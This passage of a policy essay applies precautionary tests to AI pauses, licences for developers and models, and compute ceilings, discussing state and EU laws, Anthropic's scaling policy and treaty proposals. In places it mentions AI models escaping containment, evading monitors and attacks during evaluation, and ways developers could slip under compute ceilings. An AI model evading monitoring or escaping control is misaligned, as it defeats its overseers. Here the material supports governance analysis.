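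The result depends on the assumption, which Gan acknowledges, that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger of advancing. That seems optimistic. People need time to notice and correct a model's faults before the next model arrives, so a developer that moves twice as fast may be more than twice as likely to miss something serious.

Pause advocates can avoid this assumption by including the restart in the plan. Under Gan's policy, the developer returns to its original speed by limiting capability research to an eighth of its computing power. A government that lifted a pause without such a limit would be testing only half of its measure. A government would need to enforce this limit just when companies had idle chips and investors waiting for a return.

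### Delayed cures and defences

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, many people would die because of a long pause.

The harm condition used here is a loss of human control, so these deaths would not make a pause fail the self-consistency test. They probably would if the condition were any event that kills a million people. Officials who choose loss of control as the condition still have to count the deaths when they compare the pause with other measures.

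About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually halve this number and that a one-year pause would delay the improvement by a year. The pause would then lead to roughly 30 million additional deaths, equal to slightly under 0.4% of the 8 billion people now alive. Officials who counted only deaths among people alive today would find the pause worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

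In Gan's main scenario a one-year pause lowers the risk by 60 points, but this depends on the initial figure of 75%. Starting from 5% and keeping his other assumptions, the fall would be about 4.4 points. If every catastrophe in the model meant extinction, the pause would still be worthwhile even if it were only a tenth as effective. A less severe loss of control would justify less delay, and so would safety research that achieved very little. (Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence and Charles Jones's 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI's existential risk both address this trade-off.)

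The calculation probably overestimates the medical harm of a well-designed pause. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models, and they would have more computing power if developers had to devote all of theirs to customers. The harm would come mainly from delaying discoveries that require stronger models. New treatments also need clinical trials, which take years however quickly a model proposes the drug.

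The same distinction applies to defence. During OpenAI's September halt, agents testing its security found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, to run their own code on affected systems. A total ban on using advanced models would have left that flaw for someone else to find. A halt to capability training lets defenders keep using the models they have, but an uncooperative rival could still train better ones to use in attacks. A pause is safest for defenders when it stops new capabilities everywhere and lets existing defensive work continue.

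### Power to enforce the pause

To enforce a pause, a government needs to know what companies do with their chips and to have the power to stop them. It could misuse both the information and the power. Officials might let a favoured company continue, or they might keep the strongest models for the state. If a small group gained permanent control of advanced AI this way, most people would lose control over it, just as they would if the AI escaped.

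The AI Futures Project thinks the risk of a government misusing a rule depends on the kind of rule. A cap on each company's estimated risk gives assessors discretion, which a government could use to punish a company it dislikes. A limit on computing power that applies equally to all frontier companies offers less opportunity for this. A uniform halt is also harder to abuse than a rule that follows the actual risk, though it is cruder.

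Leaving the pace to the companies concentrates power too. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, many with multi-year commitments. The paper argues that companies, investors and countries are arranged so that nobody can refuse. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that democratic processes, not any single company, should determine the pace of AI.

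The fear of concentrated power is therefore more a reason to limit a pause authority than to have none. A legislature could require the authority to publish its criteria, apply them to government projects as well as private ones, and let companies appeal to a court. Such limits would be much harder to maintain during an indefinite moratorium, because the authority would need to prevent secret development for as long as computers kept improving.

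### How the three pauses compare

The table applies the tests in order. The second column assumes a halt of a few weeks, and the third assumes that the pause binds every frontier developer able to threaten the safety target.

| Test | Halt by one developer | Coordinated pause with exit conditions | Open-ended moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-rule | Passes if preliminary evidence is enough to start it | Passes if disagreement among experts can't block or end it | Passes |
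| Target and evidence | A specific flaw in the company's security, shown by an incident | An acceptable risk for the whole industry, supported by a plausible mechanism | Risk close to zero, with the burden of proof on developers |
| Self-consistency | Passes, because rivals gain little | Passes if verification works and the restart is gradual | Probably fails, because the dangers of secret development and misused power persist |
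| Efficiency | Passes if the company can't repair the flaw safely while it continues | Passes if no cheaper measure meets the target | Fails if a conditional pause also meets the target |
| Cross-hazard consistency | Resembles halts after laboratory accidents | Resembles a pause on a defined class of pathogen research | Stricter than the usual treatment of other dangerous research |

Cross-hazard consistency gives some support to strict limits on AI, though not to a permanent ban. The AI Futures Project compares its example of a 1% monthly risk per company with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. An aircraft flying continuously for a month at that limit would be more than 10,000 times less risky, and its failure would not threaten all of humanity. The group admits that its threshold is enormously high, and proposes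 it because even 1% might be very hard to achieve during rapid progress. If it is right about the difficulty, only a long halt could bring a government's AI policy into line with its aviation rules, and even that might not be enough.

A monthly limit also permits more total risk than it appears to. Gan calculates that a developer that stayed exactly at his ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. His simulated policies have a much lower chance because their hazard is below the ceiling most of the time. A government that cares about total risk should set a limit for the whole period.

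### When a pause is disproportionate

A pause is disproportionate, in Steel's sense, if a less burdensome measure meets the same target. A company that discovers a faulty network setting should not stop all its research if it can isolate the affected computers. If independent tests showed that minimum safety shares kept the risk within the target, a government should choose them over a full pause.

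Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend a less restrictive alternative in which governments avoid overregulation in the short term, build up the ability to regulate competently, and act if it becomes clear that regulation is needed. Much of this is worth doing under any policy, since a pause also requires inspectors and reliable tests. Whether it can replace a pause depends on what "clear" means. If the government must wait until the danger is beyond dispute, the policy breaks the meta-rule. It passes if officials decide in advance that a particular warning sign, such as a model that evades its monitoring, is enough to trigger action.

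A pause also becomes disproportionate when waiting adds more danger than it removes. Gan gives a formula for the hazard that an extra month of waiting saves:

*v* = *m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of continuing to use the present model. At the start of his scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, *v* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls over time and becomes negative at month 15.9, when the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains to be made safer. Halting training is then the wrong precaution, because the danger comes from a model already in use, which developers would need to withdraw or restrict.

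Legal proportionality is stricter. If a five-year halt lowered the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point and delayed treatments for millions of patients, a court might reasonably find the halt too burdensome, even if no less burdensome measure were adequate.

### Exit conditions and review dates

The exit condition should follow from the reason for the pause. After an escape, the condition could be that an outside team with enough time and access fails to break the repaired containment without the monitors noticing. For a coordinated pause, it could be that independent assessors estimate that the risk of resuming is within the target. "When AI is safe" is not a usable condition, because nobody could say which evidence would satisfy it. If no method could satisfy the condition, the pause would become a moratorium without anyone having decided to impose one.

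Someone other than the paused companies should judge whether they have met the condition. Under Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators with employee-like access could do much of this work. They would also need authority to withhold approval, since an evaluator who can only publish a report after training resumes has little influence on the decision.

A pause should be reviewed before its side-risks become serious. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and a rival catches up in about a year, so a national pause should have its first full review within six months. Reviewers would ask what safety researchers had learned, how much computing power had accumulated, how close rivals were, and what patients and other users had lost. If the pause was producing no useful knowledge, they should change the research programme or replace the pause, because waiting alone would not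 make the next model safer.

The law also has to say what happens if the evidence is still inconclusive on the review date. It would be better to require officials to extend, change or end the pause on their best estimates, with published reasons, than to let it expire or continue automatically. Automatic expiry would let uncertainty end the protection, which the meta-rule forbids, and a pause that continued after every inconclusive review might never end. If officials miss the date, the pause could continue for a short fixed period, such as 30 days, during which they must decide.

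## Applying the tests to licences for AI developers and models

A pause stops development for everyone it covers, while a licence requirement stops each developer or model until an authority gives permission. Milder duties leave the developer free to proceed. Registration laws require it to identify itself to the government, disclosure laws require it to publish information about its models, and audit laws require it to pay an outsider to check its compliance. Officials who want to stop a release under these laws have to find the evidence and act in time. Under a licensing law, they only have to withhold permission, so missing evidence counts against the release.

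Under licensing, the developer carries the burden of proof, but it only has to meet a threshold that the authority sets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often mistake this burden for a requirement to prove with absolute certainty that a product is safe. If no developer could meet the threshold, licensing would amount to strong precaution.

Developers hold most of the evidence, which is one reason to put the burden of proof on them. Judge Weeramantry made this point in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, and Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply it to AI. Another reason is that a company has little incentive to look for harm if it may sell a product until someone shows it to be harmful. The encyclopedia also describes a compromise by Arcuri that splits the burden. Those who want to restrict an activity first provide some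 evidence that it could cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents must then supply information to get it approved.

### Refusing a safe model and approving a dangerous one

A licensing authority can refuse a model that would have done no serious harm, or approve one that goes on to cause it. Let *R* be the cost of refusing a safe model, *D* the cost of approving a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous, given the evidence. Approval has an expected cost of *p* × *D*, and refusal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Approval is the better choice when

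*p* < *R* / (*R* + *D*)

The developer therefore has to show that the probability of safety is above *D* / (*R* + *D*), a threshold that rises with the severity of the harm.

| Cost of approving a dangerous model, compared with refusing a safe one | Probability of safety the developer must show |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as high | 90% |
| 99 times as high | 99% |
| 9,999 times as high | 99.99% |

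A model that might give bad tax advice belongs near the top of the table, and one that might help someone make a pandemic virus belongs near the bottom. But tests can rarely support the highest standards. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result would apply only if the tests resembled real use.

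An authority can often avoid this difficulty by limiting the release, which reduces *D*. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a Lancaster University working paper, models a regulator that can show a red, green or amber light. Red is best when wrongly allowing an innovation would do far more harm than wrongly stopping it, and green is best in the opposite case. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, for example by letting the company run a small, time-limited test of its product.

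An example with invented figures shows how much the amber light can help. Suppose that refusing a safe model causes a loss of 1 and approving a dangerous one causes a loss of 99, so approval and refusal are equally good when the chance of danger is 1%. Under the amber light, the model is released only to vetted users. The loss is then 0.2 if the model is safe, because most people have to wait, and 10 if it is dangerous, because fewer people can misuse it. At a 1% chance of danger, full approval and refusal each have an expected loss of 0.99, compared with about 0.3 for the limited release. The limited release is the best of the three options for any chance of danger between about 0.2% and 7.4%.

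A limited release works only if the harm stays within the trial. If the model could escape or thieves could copy it, the trial might do as much damage as a full release. The authority would then have to choose between approval and refusal.

An authority with a fixed safety target would leave *R* out of the calculation and refuse any model whose risk exceeded the target, however useful the model was. It could still account for severity by setting a lower risk target for worse harms.

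### The comparison with medicines

Supporters of AI licences can appeal to consistency across hazards, because governments already require prior approval for medicines, pesticides and nuclear plants. Medicines are the most common comparison. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes the American system, in which a company must test a new drug in the laboratory and then on people under supervision before the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The company must show that the drug meets acceptable safety standards, and may be liable for unexpected harm. Monitoring continues after approval because nobody can foresee every effect.

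The trials grow in stages, usually from a few dozen people to hundreds and then thousands. Each stage limits how many people a bad drug can hurt and produces evidence for the next, which is what Randall wants from a precaution.

Drug regulators have also made both kinds of error. In the early 1960s, an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better safety data. Thousands of babies in other countries were born with severe defects after their mothers took the drug. But strict American rules delayed effective treatments. Victims of a bad approval are easier for the public to identify than patients who died waiting, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

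Steel's historical case for the meta-rule gives little support for making an AI licensing authority especially strict. It rests on governments that acted too late, mostly where companies could continue until someone proved harm. When companies need permission first, delay keeps the restriction in place. These cases are evidence for removing the demand for proof of harm, but they give little reason to think that a licensing authority would approve too much.

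AEI doubts that the medicines approach suits large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It argues that existing precautionary frameworks suit an older kind of AI, and that rules for specific applications would probably work better than general ones. Several differences between drugs and models support this doubt. A company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular illness at a particular dose, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A drug's chemistry also stays the same after approval, but developers keep modifying their models, and users connect them to other software. Finally, a drug's side effects do not normally spread from one patient to the next, but a model could help someone release a contagious virus.

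AI models are in some ways easier to license than medicines. Testers can run thousands of identical copies of a model in a day, which no drug trial allows, and a developer can switch off a closed model everywhere at once. An AI authority could therefore copy a medicines regulator's staged trials and later monitoring, and perhaps reach decisions faster. It could decide whether a developer had shown that a general-purpose model stayed within the safety target for a few named dangers, but it couldn't certify the model as safe for every use.

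### Designing a proportionate licence

A *developer licence* would cover a company's security, monitoring and record of incidents, while a *model licence* would cover the release of one model. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent it. A proportionate law could require a developer licence before training or internal use of the most capable models, and a model licence before release. It would exempt models that are clearly too weak to put the safety target at risk, because efficiency rules out burdens that aren't needed to meet that target.

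The developer should have to show something that tests can measure, because no one can demonstrate that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. The authority could ask whether the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, whether its safeguards withstand a determined attacker, and whether the developer can detect and stop an escape. Arcuri's shared burden would also work here. A short screening test could supply the initial evidence of danger, and only a model with a worrying result would need the full application.

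The time limit matters because delay can cause harm. Several American state laws define catastrophic risk partly by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Suppose a licensing law used this threshold as its harm condition and a plausible mechanism as its knowledge condition. If hospitals were waiting for a model that detects sepsis earlier, a six-month delay could plausibly lead to more than 50 deaths, so the law would fail the self-consistency test. The legislature could confine licensing to much larger harms, or it could give hospitals supervised access while the authority decides, much as some seriously ill patients can get drugs that are still in trials.

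The law could give the authority, say, 90 days to decide. Approving a model automatically after that deadline would treat the authority's unfinished work as evidence of safety, which the meta-rule forbids. Refusing it automatically would let a slow or understaffed authority ban a model without giving a reason. A temporary licence for limited use would be a better default, as long as the model can't escape and the developer can withdraw it.

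Licences should also expire and require a new decision after a major modification. The authority could suspend a licence on fairly weak evidence if the suspension is short and investigators use the time to gather more. A permanent withdrawal would need stronger evidence, especially once hospitals or power companies depend on the model. For an open model, the authority has to apply its strictest standard before publication, because withdrawing the licence later would not remove existing copies.

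### How close existing laws come

Illinois has passed a law that resembles a licensing scheme but does not let the state reject a developer's filing because a model is dangerous. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), from 1 January 2027, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Smaller frontier developers need not file, but they must still publish basic reports on their models and report critical safety incidents.

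The Act's other duties concern safety more directly. A large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it releases a model, so the state may first see the summary when the model is already available. From 2028, the developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with these duties, including its own framework, so a developer that sets lenient limits and keeps to them could pass.

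TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection would be stronger against a licence, because a licensing authority has to judge whether a company's promises are good enough, while an auditor can check whether the company kept them without having to judge that.

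New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) likewise bars developers from operating without a filed statement, which they must renew every two years. In the bill that produced the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature says developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But each company defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it decides much of what proportionality requires.

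New York may move closer to licensing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models independently and help officials review companies' safety frameworks. A licensing authority would need this kind of expertise. Governor Hochul is also considering whether to require emergency shut-off mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

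California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but gives developers 15 days to report an incident instead of New York's 72 hours. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Companies may therefore treat the shared parts of these laws as a national standard.

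The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, testing models itself and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can therefore do much of what a licensing authority does when it withdraws a licence, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

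The AI Act comes closer to prior approval for high-risk uses, such as some systems that select job applicants. Developers must assess these systems before sale, though for most such uses they can do so themselves. The first of these duties will apply from December 2027, after a delay reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

| Law or agreement | What a large developer must do before or at release | What the government can do about a dangerous model |
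|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Register and publish a summary of its risk assessments | Fine the developer if it breaks its duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Register, publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments | Fine the developer if it breaks its duties |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments | Fine the developer if it breaks its duties |
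| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Notify the Commission, and assess and reduce serious risks | Require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it |
| White House accord | Keep voluntary promises about internal controls and outside auditors | Nothing under the accord itself |

### Whether milder duties are enough

Under efficiency, a government should prefer disclosure, audits or recall powers to licensing if they meet the same safety target at a lower cost. These measures can be enough when someone will notice the danger in time and the developer can still withdraw the model. Suppose terrorists would need six months to plan an attack with a closed model's help, and the Commission could evaluate and recall the model in two months. A recall would usually prevent the attack. If the developer had published the model, a recall would come too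 late however quickly the Commission acted.

The case for licensing is therefore strongest for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a highly capable model or training one that might escape. If regulators can effectively recall a closed model with good security, requiring permission beforehand may add little. The fipronil judgment would also require the European Union to compare the effects of licensing and of not licensing before choosing.

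The milder duties also have to change what companies do. Illinois and New York cap the penalty at $3 million for each violation after the first, which a developer with annual revenue of $500 million earns in a little over two days. A developer might pay this to release a model a month early. The European fines are much larger, so companies have more reason to comply. A state could close some of this gap by raising its penalties, which would be cheaper than creating a licensing authority.

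The voluntary White House accord cannot meet a strict target by itself, but it could help a future regulator if the companies' auditors develop reliable methods.

### Whether international law already requires regulation

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI as a threat to human existence. They begin with the many environmental treaties that include the precautionary principle. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to "due diligence", the duty to take reasonable care. It applied this duty where the science is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

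The paper argues that the principle now extends beyond the environment, because treaties and courts have also applied it to public health and product safety. Many AI experts fear an irreversible catastrophe, and the paper treats this as enough to meet the principle's requirement of a serious or irreversible threat.

Under human rights law, the right to life binds states rather than companies, but it obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. A government would break this duty if it ignored a plausible danger from AI until someone proved the danger was real.

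The step beyond environmental law is the most doubtful. The paper itself cites a 2006 World Trade Organization panel finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. It also cites the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks general international law confines the principle to the environment. Others read the principle as permission to regulate rather than a duty.

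Even if the argument is right, it does not establish a duty to license. Druzin and colleagues think it would be logical to make developers show that their products are safe, but they concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay. The paper's examples of a reversed burden come from environmental agreements. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, for example, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would cause no hazard.

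In a case against Romania, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the state had not seriously evaluated certain industrial risks or informed the public about them. The ruling suggests that a weaker duty might include both steps. For AI, a government might meet such a duty with independent testing and public reports.

The argument is more useful to a government that wants to license AI than to someone trying to make a government do so. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government could use this reasoning to defend a licensing law against a foreign developer's complaint, but it would still have to treat foreign and domestic companies alike.

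### The case against prior approval

Opponents of licensing think the law should normally allow innovation. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts AI's "certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of consensus that it threatens human existence. He would postpone rules aimed at that threat until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue that precautionary policies are often based on exaggerated fears, and existing or more precise rules could deal with the real problems.

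They are right that refusing a safe model does harm. But postponing regulation until knowledge improves breaks the meta-rule unless the delay has a deadline or a trigger. The Lancaster paper argues that the weaker forms of the precautionary and innovation principles need not conflict, because both require regulators to count the full harm of each error. Under this approach, regulators would not apply a single default, whether permission or refusal, to every model.

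AEI's preference for regulating applications is a stronger objection to licensing models. A medical regulator can check whether an AI system reads scans accurately, because it knows who will use the system and what counts as a mistake. It can also require more evidence for a cancer test than for an appointment scheduler. Patients would learn little about either product from a licence for the underlying model, and requiring one would delay harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

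Nobody will apply for permission to use a model to build a biological weapon, and a model that escapes during training does so before it has any use to regulate. Rules on uses and a narrow licence for models therefore address different dangers. A government could regulate medical and financial uses through its existing agencies and require licences only for models that would have a dangerous capability whatever they were used for.

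A licence could also entrench large firms. A $20 million application would take 4% of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04% from one that earns $50 billion. Large firms can also wait longer for a decision, and can lobby for standards that match their own methods. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but it requires no approval and its heaviest duties fall on large companies, so their support doesn't show that they wanted to exclude rivals.

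The government can reduce this advantage by publishing its tests, paying for them when the applicant is small, and quickly licensing well-documented modifications of approved models. It would still need to check whether new companies are entering the market. If only two or three developers could get a licence, they would hold a dangerous amount of power, and a fault in one of their models could affect a large share of users.

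### Disagreements about facts and about the target

Much of the dispute between supporters and opponents is about facts, such as how well tests predict real harm, how many safe models an authority would refuse, whether a recall would come in time, and how many small developers would give up. A government could begin to answer these questions before it adopted a full licensing law. For example, an authority could make trial decisions on new models for two years, without the power to block them, and then compare its decisions with what the models did after release. The results would be more informative about common harms than about rare catastrophes.

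The dispute over entrenchment is also partly factual, but evidence about market shares cannot settle how much extra risk people should accept for more competition. Evidence also cannot settle which harms licences should prevent. Someone who wants to prevent every incident that kills 50 people will need to license many more models than someone concerned only with human extinction, even if they agree about how each model behaves. They may also disagree about how many patients a government may keep waiting for treatment to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

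Whether international law requires precaution for AI is a separate question of legal interpretation. If a court decided that it does, governments could no longer defend doing nothing, but they would still have to choose a level of protection and estimate whether a licence was needed to reach it.

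## Applying the tests to limits on the scale of AI training

A licensing authority decides one application at a time, whereas a scaling limit sets the same rule in advance for every training run. A *fixed ceiling* caps the amount of training computation anyone may use. A *conditional limit* lets developers keep scaling up as long as they have stated safeguards in place. Gan observes that every rule for pacing AI fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A fixed ceiling sets the maximum computation, but the models developers can train within it may become more dangerous. A conditional limit sets the required safeguards, but nobody knows how long developers will need to build them.

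### A proposed global ceiling

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, but this threshold does not limit how large a model it may train. The European Commission can update the threshold without full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

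Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed a true ceiling. They think AI developers are not on track to keep superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, under control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers planning runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Smaller runs would need no approval.

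The ceiling for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them. Nobody could stop people from using the published models, but the agreement could still stop people from greatly improving them.

Inspectors would enforce the ceiling by monitoring chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group could hardly exceed the ceiling unnoticed with one small unmonitored cluster. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if these failed, other action to disrupt their projects. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe,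 such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

Other proposals set the ceiling much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Four of them set a ceiling, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the strictest ceiling is about a hundredth of their size and the loosest about ten times their size. Scher and colleagues choose a low figure because, they admit, nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model. The meta-rule allows this, but the other tests still apply to the figure.

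### Anthropic's conditional limit

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the original policy, if Anthropic could not put the safeguards for a capability threshold in place before a model reached it, the company would stop developing and deploying such models.

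In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but moved some stricter security standards into the recommendations. It also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

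Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

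Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. The company's tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not enough to show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

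### Which models a ceiling misses and which it catches

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that capability tests cannot detect a danger that nobody has thought to test for. These are good reasons to use computation, but they do not show how closely the amount of computation corresponds to danger.

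A dangerous model stays under a ceiling on training computation if its developer trains it efficiently enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than the older GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge although both took the same amount of computation to train.

Developers can also use *distillation*, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated and took 3% of the computation. A ceiling that counts only the smaller model's training would allow this. Regulators could add the larger model's computation to the total, but they would need to know which larger model the developer had used.

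A third gap is that a ceiling on training does not cover the computation people use to run a model afterwards. "Reasoning" models do better when they work on a problem for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more to train it. If the reverse also holds, a model below the ceiling could sometimes match one trained with 10 to 100 times as much computation by using ten times as much when it runs. However, users who need very large clusters may have to go to facilities that inspectors already monitor.

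The ceiling also restricts harmless models. A weather-forecasting model might take a great deal of computation to train, even though it could not write malicious software. Exceptions can help, but an authority has to decide on each one, so a ceiling with many exceptions becomes a form of licensing.

In an invented example, developers plan 100 large training runs, 10 of which would produce a dangerous model, and the safety target requires stopping at least 9 of those 10. A ceiling that stops 30 runs, 6 of them dangerous, misses the target, so the authority lowers it until it stops 60 runs, 9 dangerous and 51 harmless. If the authority could instead inspect those 60 runs and safely let 40 of the harmless ones continue, it would meet the same target while stopping only 11 harmless runs. The ceiling therefore fails the efficiency test if the inspections cost less than the 40 useful models are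 worth.

The ceiling passes that test only where nobody can tell harmless runs from dangerous ones reliably enough. This may be true of the very largest runs, whose results are the hardest to predict, but it is much less likely to be true of a weather model.

A computation ceiling that is a poor proxy for danger also fails cross-hazard consistency, because it can allow one model and prohibit another that is equally dangerous. A difference in computation alone doesn't justify treating them differently, since the harm depends on what a model can do and who controls it. The old blood donation rules had a similar fault.

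Scher and colleagues' agreement would treat old and new models differently. Nobody could train a new model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models that were trained with 50 times as much. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, while new ones might be, because better methods could make them more capable for the same computation. This would be a relevant difference, but it became harder to rely on in September, when the company announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability.

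These faults matter less if crossing the threshold leads only to an assessment, as it does under the AI Act. The developer of a harmless model above 10²⁵ FLOP then has to do some paperwork, although a dangerous model below the threshold still goes unassessed.

### How a fixed ceiling erodes

Suppose that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a ceiling of *C* permits a model that would once have taken

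*C* × *g*ᵗ

If training efficiency triples each year, developers under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP can do after three years what once took 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because 3³ is 27. If it grows sixfold each year, the figure is about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because 6³ is 216. To keep the original level of protection, officials would have to lower the ceiling to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first case and 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP in the second.

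The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, but its range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

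Other methods give still more varied results. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed, which leaves out much of the gain from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation any model has used to reach each level of capability. Its sixtyfold figure depends partly on the weight given to each level. Epoch AI's article reports estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and offers tenfold as a guess, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

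The table shows what these rates imply for a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column assumes that officials think danger would begin at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, so they start with a tenfold safety margin.

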